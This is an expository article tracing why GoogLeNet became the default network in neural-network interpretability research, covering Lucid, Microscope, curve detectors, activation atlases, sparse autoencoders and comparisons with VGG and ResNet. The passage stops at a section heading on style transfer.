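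- synthetic tuning curves, which plot a channel's response to artificial test patterns

Tuning curves come from neuroscience, where researchers might show an animal lines at different angles and record how strongly a cell responds to each. These curves can show a gradual preference that a single optimized image does not.

OpenAI gave three reasons for building Microscope. First, looking up a channel took seconds, while generating its image took minutes. OpenAI said this speed had been essential for finding unexpected features such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. Second, links to individual channels let readers examine a claim immediately. Third, visualizing networks systematically could take hundreds of GPU hours, and OpenAI wanted people without such resources to be able to do this research.

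### Checking the car detector

OpenAI's example of a claim worth checking is that channel 4c:447 detects cars and is built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). This combines four claims, one about what each of the three channels detects and one about the connections between them.

A reader would start with the feature visualization of 4c:447. The program added everything in that image to raise the channel's activation, so if the image shows a car, the parts of a car excite the channel. A wheel alone would not be enough to show that the channel detects cars, because the appendix to *Feature Visualization* mentions many wheel detectors in the same layer, and 4c:447 might be one of them.

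The dataset examples show how the channel responds to real photographs. If the top examples included cats as well as cars, the channel would be polysemantic. But photographs of cars also contain wheels and windows, so detectors for wheels, windows and cars could all have cars among their dataset examples. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, discusses the same problem for channel 4b:409, whose top photographs show dogs' heads. They would look much the same if the channel detected only snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The feature visualization helps to decide between these possibilities, because it contains eyes, snout and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head.

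Together, the two kinds of image can provide good evidence that 4c:447 detects cars, 4b:373 detects wheels and 4b:237 detects windows, but they cannot rule out other patterns that activate these channels rarely or weakly.

They also can't establish that the car detector is built from the other two, because a network could contain all three detectors without strongly connecting them. To check this, a reader needs the weights, which OpenAI published on separate pages for GoogLeNet. Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors report that 4c:447 responds to windows at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom. This arrangement makes the claim much more convincing than two large weights would. It also implies that an upside-down car should activate the channel less than an upright one, which anyone with the network can test.

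Saying that the car detector, 4c:447, is "built from" wheel and window detectors leaves out its other inputs. The links in Olah and colleagues' diagram of the car circuit include a third channel from the previous layer, 4b:491. Module 4b has 512 channels, and 4c:447 belongs to a branch with 5-by-5 filters, so 512 × 25 = 12,800 displayed weights lead into it. The wheel and window detectors account for 50 of these weights, though they may well be among the most important inputs.

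The displayed weights are also an approximation. Module 4c first reduces its 512 input channels to 24 mixtures, applies a ReLU, and only then applies the 5-by-5 filters. To get one weight from an input channel c to the car detector at filter position p, OpenAI's researchers multiplied the two steps together:

W(p, c) = Σ over r of V(p, r) · U(r, c)

Here U(r, c) is the weight from channel c to mixture r, and V(p, r) is the weight from mixture r to the car detector. The formula ignores the ReLU between the steps, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose one mixture gives the wheel channel a weight of 1 and another channel a weight of −2, and the car detector gives this mixture a weight of 3. The displayed weights would then be 3 for the wheel channel and −6 for the other.

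| Wheel channel | Other channel | Mixture before ReLU | Mixture after ReLU | Predicted effect on car detector | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The prediction is right as long as the mixture stays positive. Based on the weights, the car detector in the last row appears to be inhibited, but the ReLU has removed the effect altogether.

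To show that the network relies on these connections, a researcher would have to change them and see whether its response to cars changes. Microscope's images cannot be used for this test because they were made in advance from fixed weights. A reader could use the site to check what the channels detect, but would need the weights to check how the car detector works and an experiment to check whether the explanation is right.

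### Whether the tools widened the choice

In principle, both tools made it easier to use networks other than GoogLeNet. Lucid's zoo removed most of the work of loading another network, and Microscope provided finished images for at least seven others. A channel in VGG-19, for example, was now as quick to look up as one in GoogLeNet, so GoogLeNet lost one of its main advantages over those networks. According to The Next Web, the site's stated primary value was supporting "long-term comparative study" of networks.

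Researchers at OpenAI still spent most of their time on GoogLeNet. In his 2020 talk, after Microscope's release, Olah said the work was "mostly focused on one model" and called GoogLeNet the obvious target for a complete explanation, "given our investment". By then, his team thought it understood about 3,000 channels quite well. The team had also published the weights of GoogLeNet's channels in browsable form, which made claims about their connections easy to check.

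The team could generate images for any network, so the availability of ready-made images cannot explain this choice. But it could not quickly reproduce its knowledge of individual channels. A researcher who already knows which channels in 4b detect wheels can begin to explain a car detector in 4c, but on a new network they would have to identify the wheel detectors first.

Researchers elsewhere may have had more reason to care about defaults, but there is less evidence for this. *Summit* (2019), a system that summarizes which channels matter to a network's predictions, uses GoogLeNet for its demonstrations, although its methods also apply to other networks. The paper calls GoogLeNet "prevalent" and follows earlier interpretability research in treating the nine modules as its main layers. This is clearer evidence for the influence of an established convention than for the influence of Lucid's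 tutorial. A record of which networks Lucid users loaded would be better evidence.

Lucid and Microscope can explain only part of GoogLeNet's popularity, because it was already the default when they appeared. DeepDream used GoogLeNet in 2015, and the full catalog of its channels appeared in 2017, before Lucid existed. The tools probably widened the choice of network for people testing a visualization method, who can repeat an experiment on several networks without knowing much about any of them. I expect they narrowed it for people studying particular channels, because each published finding about the Lucid weights made those weights more useful to the next researcher.

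### The tools in 2026

Lucid is no longer maintained. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists its repository as archived, with the last change in February 2023. The library depends on TensorFlow 1 and never officially supported TensorFlow 2. Colab users could once switch back to TensorFlow 1 with one command, but Colab has dropped that option, so the notebooks, which used to need no setup, don't run there as published. The model zoo notebook is also written in Python 2, which current versions of Python can't run. At least one unofficial copy of Lucid adds support for TensorFlow 2.

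Lucent, the PyTorch adaptation, is in better condition, but it is unclear whether it is still maintained. According to its documentation, Lim Swee Kiat wrote the original adaptation, Tom Lieberum later developed it, and the project is under active development. The latest release listed by piwheels' *torch-lucent* dates from May 2021, although Ecosyste.ms records a change to the code in March 2025. *PyTorch + Lucid = Lucent*, a modified copy intended partly for teaching, describes the original as seemingly abandoned and incompatible with Colab's current libraries. Bozoukov's 2025 study used Lucent, so researchers could still get it to work, but newcomers will probably need to install older versions of some packages.

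It is uncertain whether Microscope still works. OpenAI's announcement still linked to it in 2026, and there is no clear record of a shutdown, but the link does not prove that the images are still available. Their availability matters more than that of most websites because OpenAI meant Microscope's pages to be permanent references for claims about individual channels.

One unofficial replacement for Microscope shows an optimized image for each GoogLeNet channel beside its ten strongest dataset examples, each cropped to the relevant part. Another, Youngjin Shin's *Feature Visualization* playground, covers more than 1,500 units. Both are limited to GoogLeNet, so neither offers Microscope's comparisons between networks. Before using either to check a claim about 4c:447, a reader would also have to confirm that it uses the Lucid weights. The 2017 appendix is a safer way to look at the channel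 itself because it catalogs those weights, but it does not show how the car detector connects to wheels and windows.

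## Research built on the shared network and what carried over to others

Because researchers kept using the Lucid weights, they could build on one another's descriptions of individual channels. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* showed that channel 4e:55 responds to cats, foxes and cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues used the same channel to explain why polysemantic channels make a network hard to understand. That year, OpenAI researchers could not work out what channel 44 of conv2d1 detects. In 2024, Liv Gorton looked up that channel by its number for *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* and split it into simpler features.

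### Connecting channels to the network's answers

The 2017 catalog shows that GoogLeNet has channels for floppy ears, but not whether those channels matter when the network labels a photograph "Labrador retriever". Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates this with a calculation called attribution:

attribution of channel c to class k = a(c) · ∂sₖ/∂a(c)

Here a(c) is the channel's activation and sₖ is the class score. Suppose a floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4, and a small increase in it would raise the Labrador score by half that increase and lower a cat score by a quarter of it. The channel's attribution is then 2 for the Labrador and −1 for the cat. An interactive diagram in the article calculates these attributions for the channels of 4d. It compares two possible labels for a photograph, shows an image of each channel that favors one or the other, and marks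 where in the photograph the channel is active.

The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear. This is accurate for layer 5b, because the network only averages and weights its maps afterwards, but less accurate for 4d, which is followed by several ReLUs and a max-pooling layer. Google's article acknowledges that many attribution methods had turned out unreliable, and describes its own method as most trustworthy between neighboring layers.

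The article also tries to reduce the number of things a person has to look at. For a photograph 224 pixels square, 4d has 528 channels at 196 positions, or 103,488 activations. A technique called non-negative matrix factorization approximates this table V as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers:

V ≈ W · H

W holds each group's strength at each position, and H holds the mixture of channels that makes up each group. With six groups, the two tables contain 4,344 numbers, about 4% of the original. The groups are easier to understand than hundreds of channels, but the program calculates new ones for every photograph, so nobody can catalog them as Schubert cataloged the channels.

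### Activation atlases and the move to OpenAI

Some of the researchers had changed employers by the time of the next large project, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, published in March 2019. OpenAI listed Olah and Schubert as its own researchers and Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson as co-authors at Google. A year later Carter was also at OpenAI, so three of the seven people who wrote the 2018 article had moved there from Google. They kept studying GoogLeNet and could still use what they knew about its channels, because Google had already released the network's weights.

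An activation atlas is a map of the combinations of channels that are often active together. The team made one as follows:

1. They ran one million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each.
2. They used UMAP, an algorithm that arranges complex data on a flat map, to place similar sets of activations near each other.
3. They drew a grid over the map and averaged the activations in each cell.
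4. They generated an image for each average and labeled it with the class it most supported.

For the images, the program compares the activations h at one position with the target average v. It maximizes

(h · v) · cos(h, v)ⁿ

where cos(h, v) is 1 if the two have the same proportions and n sets how much that matters. The first factor alone could grow large because a few channels were extremely active. The second favors images that activate the channels in the right proportions.

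In the atlas of layer 4c, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs, bare ground, beaches and water. Another region shows people, although few ImageNet classes are kinds of people. Sand and water have separate regions in 4c, while 5b combines them in one region that supports the class "sandbar".

The researchers also tested their understanding of the atlas by using it to predict GoogLeNet's mistakes. One group of activations seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. So they predicted that pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale would make GoogLeNet label it a great white shark, and the prediction was correct. Similarly, adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan made the network label it a wok.

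They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and about two in five photographs changed to the predicted class. Choosing the best corner and size raised this to about one in two. OpenAI reports success rates of 45% for the noodle patch and up to 93% for other patches. The team also tried patches of random noise to check that the effect did not come just from covering part of the picture.

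This is stronger evidence than appealing images, because a person used the atlas to predict a mistake that the network then made. But the researchers chose promising pairs of classes and tested only GoogLeNet. The noodle patch might also work on other classifiers trained on ImageNet, if ImageNet's photographs often show noodles in woks. The baseball patch depends on how this network reuses a feature, so I am less confident that it would transfer. We can't settle this from the atlases, because they are hard to compare even between slightly different networks.

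### Sorting 1,056 channels into families

In March 2020, OpenAI researchers and outside collaborators began publishing Circuits, a series of Distill articles that studied single channels and the weights between them in detail. Olah and colleagues opened the series with three claims, which they called speculative: networks contain features that people can understand, the weights connecting those features form understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Most of the evidence for the first two claims came from GoogLeNet.

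The next article sorted all 1,056 channels of the first five layers into families, which are sets of channels that detect the same thing at different angles or in different colors. The researchers determined what each channel detects from its feature visualization, its dataset examples and its weights to the layers on either side.

| Layer | Channels | Typical families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | edges, color contrasts |
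| conv2d1 | 64 | edges regardless of which side is darker |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines (about a quarter of the layer), corners, tiny curves, textures |
| 3a | 256 | curves, small circles, triangles, absence of color |
| 3b | 480 | object boundaries, fuller curves, spirals, fur, early heads |

According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85% of the channels in the first layer belong to two simple families, while layer 3b has more than a dozen complex ones. The researchers said they chose the families partly for convenience, and they had looked at some channels for only a few minutes. The sorting is most useful as an index for later researchers deciding where to look.

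It also makes some circuits easy to read. For example, the channels in 3a that detect black-and-white areas have almost entirely negative weights from color detectors in the previous layer, so any color suppresses them.

Circuits in later layers can be more surprising. Olah and colleagues traced dog heads through four layers and found separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later channel responds to both. It would have been simpler for the network to detect any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

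Olah and colleagues also followed the car detector, 4c:447, into the next layer. There the network spreads the car feature over several channels that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car channel. They call this superposition and suggest that it saves channels, since later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. Superposition also makes circuits much harder to read. If two connected channels each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

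### Curve detectors, from pictures to weights

The researchers studied curve detectors more thoroughly than any other family. Olah noticed in mid-2018 that several channels respond to curves at different angles. The team expected to understand them in a week, but spent months on them. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examine ten of these channels in 3b, mainly 3b:379. Feature visualizations of these channels always show curves, even when a diversity term pushes the images to differ.

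Dataset examples were less clear, because many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks. To check whether the channel detects clocks, the researchers multiplied the activations in 3a by the weights that lead to 3b:379 and generated an image from the result. The image showed that the curved edges had activated the channel.

Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing their activations. He labeled them as curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing direction, or unrelated. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, but strong activations are rare. The channel is active at only about 11% of positions, and usually weakly.

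To judge how much the weak activations matter, the researchers weighted each activation level by how often it occurs. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 at a hundred positions and 50 at four positions. The weak activations are 25 times as common, but the strong ones contribute 200 of the total 300. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the activation of 3b:379.

The researchers attribute much of the remaining 45% to subtle curves that Cammarata missed, and to noise. Images generated from the weights showed faint curves in many patches labeled "unrelated". However, they made this second check knowing what they hoped to find, so it is weaker evidence than the blind labels.

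Simple curves drawn by a program gave the researchers more control. These drawings raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average, and their color and brightness made little difference. They also exposed two weaknesses. Barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift a channel's activation by several standard deviations, and there were gaps between the ten channels' preferred angles where no channel responded strongly. "Double curve" channels, which respond to two very different angles, partly fill these gaps.

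The weights show how the network detects a curve. Each curve detector in 3b has a 5-by-5 grid of weights for each simpler curve detector in 3a. When the two detectors respond most strongly to the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the 3b detector adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along that path. Detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights along the same path.

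In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by building curve detectors with hand-set weights in a network of about 50,000 parameters. On drawn curves of many angles and radii, these detectors responded much as GoogLeNet's do, though they handled color and texture less well. The experiment shows that the proposed method is enough to detect curves, but it does not rule out that GoogLeNet also uses other methods. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what many of the smaller weights do.

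The sorted list of channels then led to a finding about GoogLeNet's branches. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) report that all 30 curve-related channels of 3b are in its 5-by-5 branch, which has only 96 of the module's 480 channels. If the channels were distributed at random, the probability of this would be below 0.2³⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹. Filter size may explain only part of this. A larger filter can cover more of a curve, but the 5-by-5 branch of 3a specializes in color and contains no curve detectors. Voss and colleagues suggest that training reinforces small differences between branches, so that once a branch's first step supplies features useful for detecting curves, its second step is more likely to learn to detect them.

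### Whether the same features recur in other networks

These findings would matter less if they applied only to one set of weights. Olah and colleagues compare the problem to anatomy. If every species had completely different organs, biologists would have little reason to study animals other than humans and a few domestic species. Likewise, if networks have little in common, researchers should concentrate on the few that matter most to society, and a classifier from 2014 would be a strange choice. But if the same features recur across networks, a small, familiar one is a sensible place to start.

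Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet as well as in GoogLeNet, and some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places. They called this evidence "anecdotal", but a shared quirk makes it more persuasive. Curve detectors also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and *Curve Detectors* reports the same preference in many networks, including ones trained on Places. Nobody knows why the preference exists, so it is unlikely that researchers saw it in other networks just because they thought a curve detector should have it.

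*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) provides the best evidence that features found in GoogLeNet also occur in other networks, because it compares weights as well as images. GoogLeNet has 15 of these detectors in layer 3a. Each uses the same two groups of earlier channels, one for fine textures and one for smooth areas. On one side, the detector adds the first group and subtracts the second, and on the other side it does the reverse. Similar detectors appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

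The researchers found the same two groups when they factorized the weights leading to such detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the ResNet. GoogLeNet's reductions force channels through a few mixtures, which might have made the two groups look artificially neat, but the groups also appear in networks without this bottleneck.

Some larger patterns recur too. In the first layer of AlexNet, one of the two branches specializes in black-and-white edges and the other in color. Voss and colleagues found the same division whenever they retrained AlexNet, and in other designs with two branches, even when they trained on Places. But architecture can prevent a pattern from recurring. *Weight Banding* describes horizontal stripes that appear in the weights of the last convolutional layers of GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 but not in AlexNet.

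All these comparisons started with GoogLeNet or AlexNet and looked for their features in other networks. They can show that a feature is common, but they would miss features in other networks that GoogLeNet lacks. An unbiased comparison would also have to catalog the other networks from scratch, work that researchers avoided by staying with GoogLeNet.

The many dogs in the training data raise a more serious objection for the later layers. The OpenAI researchers themselves suspected that the fur detectors in 3b, which respond where fur parts, were specific to ImageNet's emphasis on dogs. The left and right pathways for dog heads may be as well. The car feature even ends up in dog channels, so the dogs affect how the network represents unrelated objects. The evidence from Places mainly concerns edges, colors, curves and changes in texture, which appear in almost any collection of photographs.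 It supports the claim that low-level features recur, but gives very little indication of whether a network trained on other pictures would have anything like GoogLeNet's 4c or 4d.

### CLIP and language models

In 2021, Gabriel Goh, who had worked on the curve detectors, and his colleagues studied CLIP using feature visualizations and dataset examples, the methods they had used on GoogLeNet. OpenAI had trained CLIP on very different data, to match images with their captions instead of assigning them to 1,000 classes. One channel in CLIP responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Others responded to emotions, famous people or regions of the world.

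The researchers again used their understanding of CLIP to predict a mistake. When they attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Their methods did not explain how CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco. They found no San Francisco channel and no simple combination of channels that accounted for it.

GoogLeNet's catalog lists no channel that responds to a fictional character in both pictures and text, so it was no help in identifying such channels elsewhere. The methods carried over to other networks much better than the descriptions of particular channels did.

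Researchers then shifted their attention from image classifiers to language models. Olah left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, where he and others looked for circuits in language models. Superposition, which he and his colleagues had described in GoogLeNet, became a central problem in this work. In 2023, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models and recovered many understandable features from polysemantic units. Gorton then applied this method to GoogLeNet.

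### The return to GoogLeNet with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder treats a layer's activations x at one position as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed combination of channels, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature at this position, and b is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero at any one position. With more features than channels, a feature that the network spreads over several channels can have its own dᵢ.

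Gorton and Bozoukov used different versions of the method on different parts of the network.

| | Gorton (2024) | Bozoukov (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | conv2d0 to 3b | 4a to 4e |
| Features for each channel | 2 to 8 | 16 |
| How features stay sparse | a penalty on their total strength | only the 32 strongest count |
| Positions sampled per photograph | 10, favoring strong activations | the 10 strongest |
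| Activations used in training | 5 billion | about 1 billion per autoencoder |

Gorton first had to make sure that the network matched the original. Lucent's copy handled local response normalization slightly differently, which changed its behavior significantly. Gorton corrected this and submitted the fix to Lucent. Bozoukov also used Lucent and does not mention the problem. Even with shared weights, results are comparable only if the surrounding code performs the same calculation.

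For 3b, Gorton trained the autoencoder on the 5-by-5 branch, where Voss and colleagues had found the curve detectors. It could learn 768 features, eight for each of the branch's 96 channels. Gorton then repeated the 2020 tests with drawn curves. Some features matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at angles between the ones those detectors covered. The network had already been detecting these curves, though no single channel was dedicated to them.

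The double curve channel 3b:359 split mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. In these, the feature for both curves was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger. This supports the suspicion but also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

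A later autoencoder trained on all of 3b showed that features are spread across branches, where Gorton had assumed each would stay within one. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in the 5-by-5 branch. Curve features were still among the most concentrated, so the 2021 finding holds as a tendency. But an autoencoder trained on one branch misses whatever the network stores across several.

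Bozoukov therefore trained on whole modules. In 4b and 4c, features associated with the 5-by-5 branch often detect animals in a particular position or orientation. In 4d and 4e, they tend to detect particular kinds of animal. Color features in 4d rely more on the 1-by-1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a circuit from features for left-facing and right-facing animals in 4b to a general animal feature in 4c, and then to features for dog fur and legs in 4d. This circuit resembles the one for dog heads that Olah and colleagues had described five years earlier.

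The evidence that these features belong to the 5-by-5 branch is weaker than it looks. For the animal feature in 4c, Bozoukov reports that the branch accounts for about 40% of the "total norm". The branch has 64 of the module's 512 channels, or 12.5%. If the norm is the usual square root of the sum of squares, the branch would account for √0.125, or 35%, even if the feature were spread evenly over all 512 channels, so the feature would be barely specialized. Bozoukov also presents selected examples instead of a full count, whereas Voss and colleagues could count all 30 curve-related channels because others had already sorted the whole layer.

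## Whether size, architecture and training data explain the choice

A common explanation for GoogLeNet's popularity is its size, architecture and training data. These could each help a researcher, but they explain the choice only if they set GoogLeNet apart from AlexNet and VGG-16, which researchers could also have chosen. GoogLeNet was small enough for people to examine completely, yet accurate enough to be interesting. It had no residual connections, which made its weights easier to read. Its training photographs came from ImageNet, which covers a wide range of subjects.

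| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional channels | 1,376 | 4,224 | 5,808 | about 15,000 |
| Units in hidden fully connected layers | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual connections | no | no | no | yes |
| ImageNet training | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Trained copy public by mid-2015 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The clearest reason stated at the time for using GoogLeNet was that its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", as Google wrote in 2018. Google said its researchers were still investigating why. Size, architecture or training data might be the cause, but Google did not name any of them.

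### A network small enough to examine

The number of channels cannot explain why GoogLeNet was chosen in 2015, because DeepDream maximizes a whole layer and nobody has to examine single channels. The amount of computation is a better candidate, since each DeepDream step takes about a tenth as much on GoogLeNet as on VGG-16. AlexNet needed even less, but Mordvintsev's AlexNet images had lacked detail. GoogLeNet may therefore have been the network that gave him good pictures with the least computation. This is an inference from those figures, though, and the group behind the 2015 live stream was able to use VGG-16 despite the extra computation.

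Channel counts began to matter in 2017, when Schubert cataloged GoogLeNet, and mattered more once researchers started interpreting weights. The number of possible connections between two layers is the product of their widths. GoogLeNet's modules 4b and 4c, with 512 channels each, have 262,144 possible connections. Two of ResNet-50's last blocks, with 2,048 output channels each, have about 4.2 million. This is a good reason to prefer GoogLeNet to ResNet-50, but not to prefer it to VGG-16, whose widest convolutional layers also have 512 channels.

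VGG-16 has more units to explain than GoogLeNet only if the count includes its fully connected layers. With them it has 12,416, more than twice as many as GoogLeNet, but researchers can leave those layers out, as style transfer does.

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers cited size as a reason to begin with GoogLeNet's first five layers, which have fewer channels and shorter circuits. But Olah explained the choice of network by pointing to the work his team had already put into it.

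### Reading weights without residual connections

The argument about residual connections starts from the aim of reading a network's weights. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares them to the compiled instructions of a computer program and calls them the fundamental thing to understand. In a plain network, leaving out biases and pooling, the activations h of layer l depend only on those of the layer before:

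hₗ = ReLU(Wₗ · hₗ₋₁)

A researcher who knows what the channels in one layer detect can read from the weights how the next layer combines those channels. Olah and colleagues describe GoogLeNet this way and define a circuit's connections as the weights between adjacent layers.

In a ResNet, each block adds its result to a running sum:

h₁ = h₀ + F₁(h₀)

h₂ = h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₁)

h₃ = h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₁) + F₃(h₂)

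Each block in a ResNet adds to the channels it receives, and the original ResNet also applies a ReLU after each addition. Suppose three blocks in a row add 3, −1 and 2 to a channel that started at zero, so that it now holds 4. If a later detector gives the channel a weight of 0.5, the channel contributes 2 to that detector, with 1.5 from the first block, −0.5 from the second and 1 from the third. The weight does not show this division, so a researcher who wants to explain the detector has to trace contributions from every earlier block. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, which makes 120 pairs to consider instead of the 15 adjacent ones.

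This makes the work harder but not impossible. Researchers later looked for circuits in language models, which have residual connections too.

The argument also can't explain why Mordvintsev chose GoogLeNet, because He and colleagues published ResNet in December 2015, six months after DeepDream. Nor did residual connections deter everyone afterwards. Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) studied them in *Visualizing Residual Networks* because these networks might contradict the usual picture of local features followed by increasingly global ones. That possibility is a reason to study a ResNet for researchers who want to know how networks in general work.

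AlexNet and VGG-16 have no residual connections either, and VGG-16 fits the argument better than GoogLeNet does. Each of its convolutional layers reads directly from the one before, sometimes after max pooling. GoogLeNet's modules are more complicated:

| Route from one module's output to the next | Channels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| one 1-by-1 convolution | 1,680 | 31% |
| a reduction and a ReLU, then a larger convolution | 3,072 | 56% |
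| max pooling, then a 1-by-1 convolution | 736 | 13% |

The simple formula is therefore exact for fewer than a third of the 5,488 channels in the nine modules. For the 56% that pass through a reduction, the weights that researchers read are an approximation. Someone choosing a network only for readable weights would have had good reason to pick VGG-16.

*Branch Specialization* reports that ResNet blocks can behave like branches and specialize in different features, so the contrast between branches and residual blocks is not absolute either.

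Olah and his co-authors wrote that they would take their examples from GoogLeNet "for now" and expected their claims to hold for other networks, so they did not present its architecture as essential to their work.

### Where the 2017 method fails

Another possible reason to avoid ResNets is that the 2017 visualization method often produces poor images for them. Fel and colleagues found that it failed on ResNet50V2 (a revised ResNet-50) and on vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and relate them to one another. Adding more random transformations did not help.

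Fel and his co-authors suspect that depth is the cause. The 2017 method only slows the growth of fine waves, which eventually spoil the picture in very deep networks. To check this, they used a vision transformer to make ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and averaged the strength of the waves across the images. The images had much more fine detail than ImageNet photographs. They did not see this excess in VGG or in LeNet, a much older and smaller network.

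Their own method, MACO, prevents fine waves from growing. It describes a picture by the strength r and the phase φ of each wave, where the phase determines the position of the wave's crests:

x = F⁻¹( r · e^{iφ} )

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together to make the picture. MACO fixes each wave's strength at its average over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases.

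Fel and colleagues scored the two methods on images of ImageNet classes from three networks, including FlexiViT, a variant of the vision transformer. "Distance" measures how far an image's activations lie from those of real photographs of its class. FID compares the whole set of images with real photographs. Lower is better for both. The last column gives the average share of images that six other classifiers assigned to the intended class.

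| Network | Method | Distance | FID | Recognized by other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 2017 method | 1,837 | 318 | 38% |
| ResNet50V2 | MACO | 1,248 | 313 | 91% |
| Vision transformer | 2017 method | 1,817 | 258 | 40% |
| Vision transformer | MACO | 1,097 | 242 | 64% |
| FlexiViT | 2017 method | 1,815 | 250 | 40% |
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1,473 | 231 | 81% |

MACO did better on every measure, though by very different amounts. For ResNet50V2, recognition more than doubled while FID improved by less than 2%. The distance and FID scores are better for images that resemble photographs, and MACO partly builds in that resemblance. Fel and his co-authors acknowledge that a realistic image need not be a good explanation.

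Excess fine detail may also be only part of the problem. On FlexiViT, the researchers removed MACO's other components one by one, leaving only the fixed wave strengths. The distance was then 707, against 736 for the 2017 method without its transformations, and FID was slightly worse (325 against 313). These distances are on a different scale from those in the table above. Most of MACO's advantage on FlexiViT depended on random crops, added noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas.

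These results can't separate the effects of depth and residual connections. Vision transformers also add each block's output to a running sum, so every network on which the 2017 method failed has residual connections. VGG and LeNet have none, but they are also shallower. A fairer test could use networks that Kaiming He and colleagues had already trained, a plain and a residual version with 18 layers and another pair with 34. If the method failed only on the two 34-layer networks, depth would be responsible. If it failed only on the two residual networks, the connections would be responsible.

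The other evidence tends to favor depth over residual connections as the explanation. Olah and his colleagues show recognizable curve detectors from an early part of a ResNet, which has residual connections but few layers before it. MACO improved the ResNet's images without removing its residual connections. When Fel's team asked people to predict which images would activate a network, ResNet-50 was no harder to predict than VGG-16.

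The safer conclusion is therefore that the network should not be too deep. This would favor GoogLeNet, whose 22 layers put it much closer to VGG-16 than to ResNet-50, although Fel and colleagues did not test GoogLeNet. Poor images could have discouraged researchers from moving to a ResNet after 2017, but they don't explain why researchers preferred GoogLeNet to VGG-16.

### Training on ImageNet

Varied training data probably does help. *Understanding RL Vision* studies a network that learned to play CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels, and proposes a "diversity hypothesis" that networks become easier to interpret as their training environments become more varied. Its evidence is a relationship between how interpretable a network is and how well it performs on new levels. If the hypothesis also holds for photographs, ImageNet's 1,000 classes should produce more understandable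 channels than a narrow collection would.

But ImageNet can't explain a preference for GoogLeNet, since AlexNet, VGG-16 and the usual ResNet-50 were also trained on it. It also wasn't essential to DeepDream, because many of the original pictures came from the copy of GoogLeNet trained on Places. ImageNet helps to explain only why researchers studied this kind of classifier.

### Google's own network, public weights and adapted code

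A rival explanation is circumstance rather than GoogLeNet's technical merits. Google employees invented DeepDream using a Google network, a trained copy was already public, and other people then wrote code around that network.

GoogLeNet's origin at Google probably mattered, but Mordvintsev had started with AlexNet, so he was not restricted to Google's networks. Its origin also doesn't explain why researchers stayed with the 2014 version. Google later released InceptionV3 and InceptionV4, which are more accurate and, like GoogLeNet, have no residual connections. Both are larger and deeper, so GoogLeNet's smaller size may have been a reason to stay with it. GoogLeNet also had existing descriptions of its channels, which the later networks lacked.

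DeepDream could not have spread without public weights. In mid-2015 this requirement ruled out ResNet, but it did not favor GoogLeNet over AlexNet or VGG-16, whose weights people could also download for the same software.

Code adapted to GoogLeNet better explains why the choice lasted, because such code accumulates. The layer names in the DeepDream notebook were an early example. People outside Google soon adapted the method itself to the network. Fel and colleagues cite a page by Audun Øygard on visualizing GoogLeNet's classes, dated July 29, 2015, six weeks after *Inceptionism*.

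Google's researchers also had to reduce the noise from GoogLeNet's max pooling before they could use its gradients for attribution. For a block with activations of 6, 3 and 1, their 2018 code split the derivative 60%, 30% and 10% instead of giving it all to the 6. It then canceled the remaining checkerboard pattern. GoogLeNet was not especially convenient in this respect, but other researchers could reuse the correction once someone had written it.

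### Why style transfer settled on VGG

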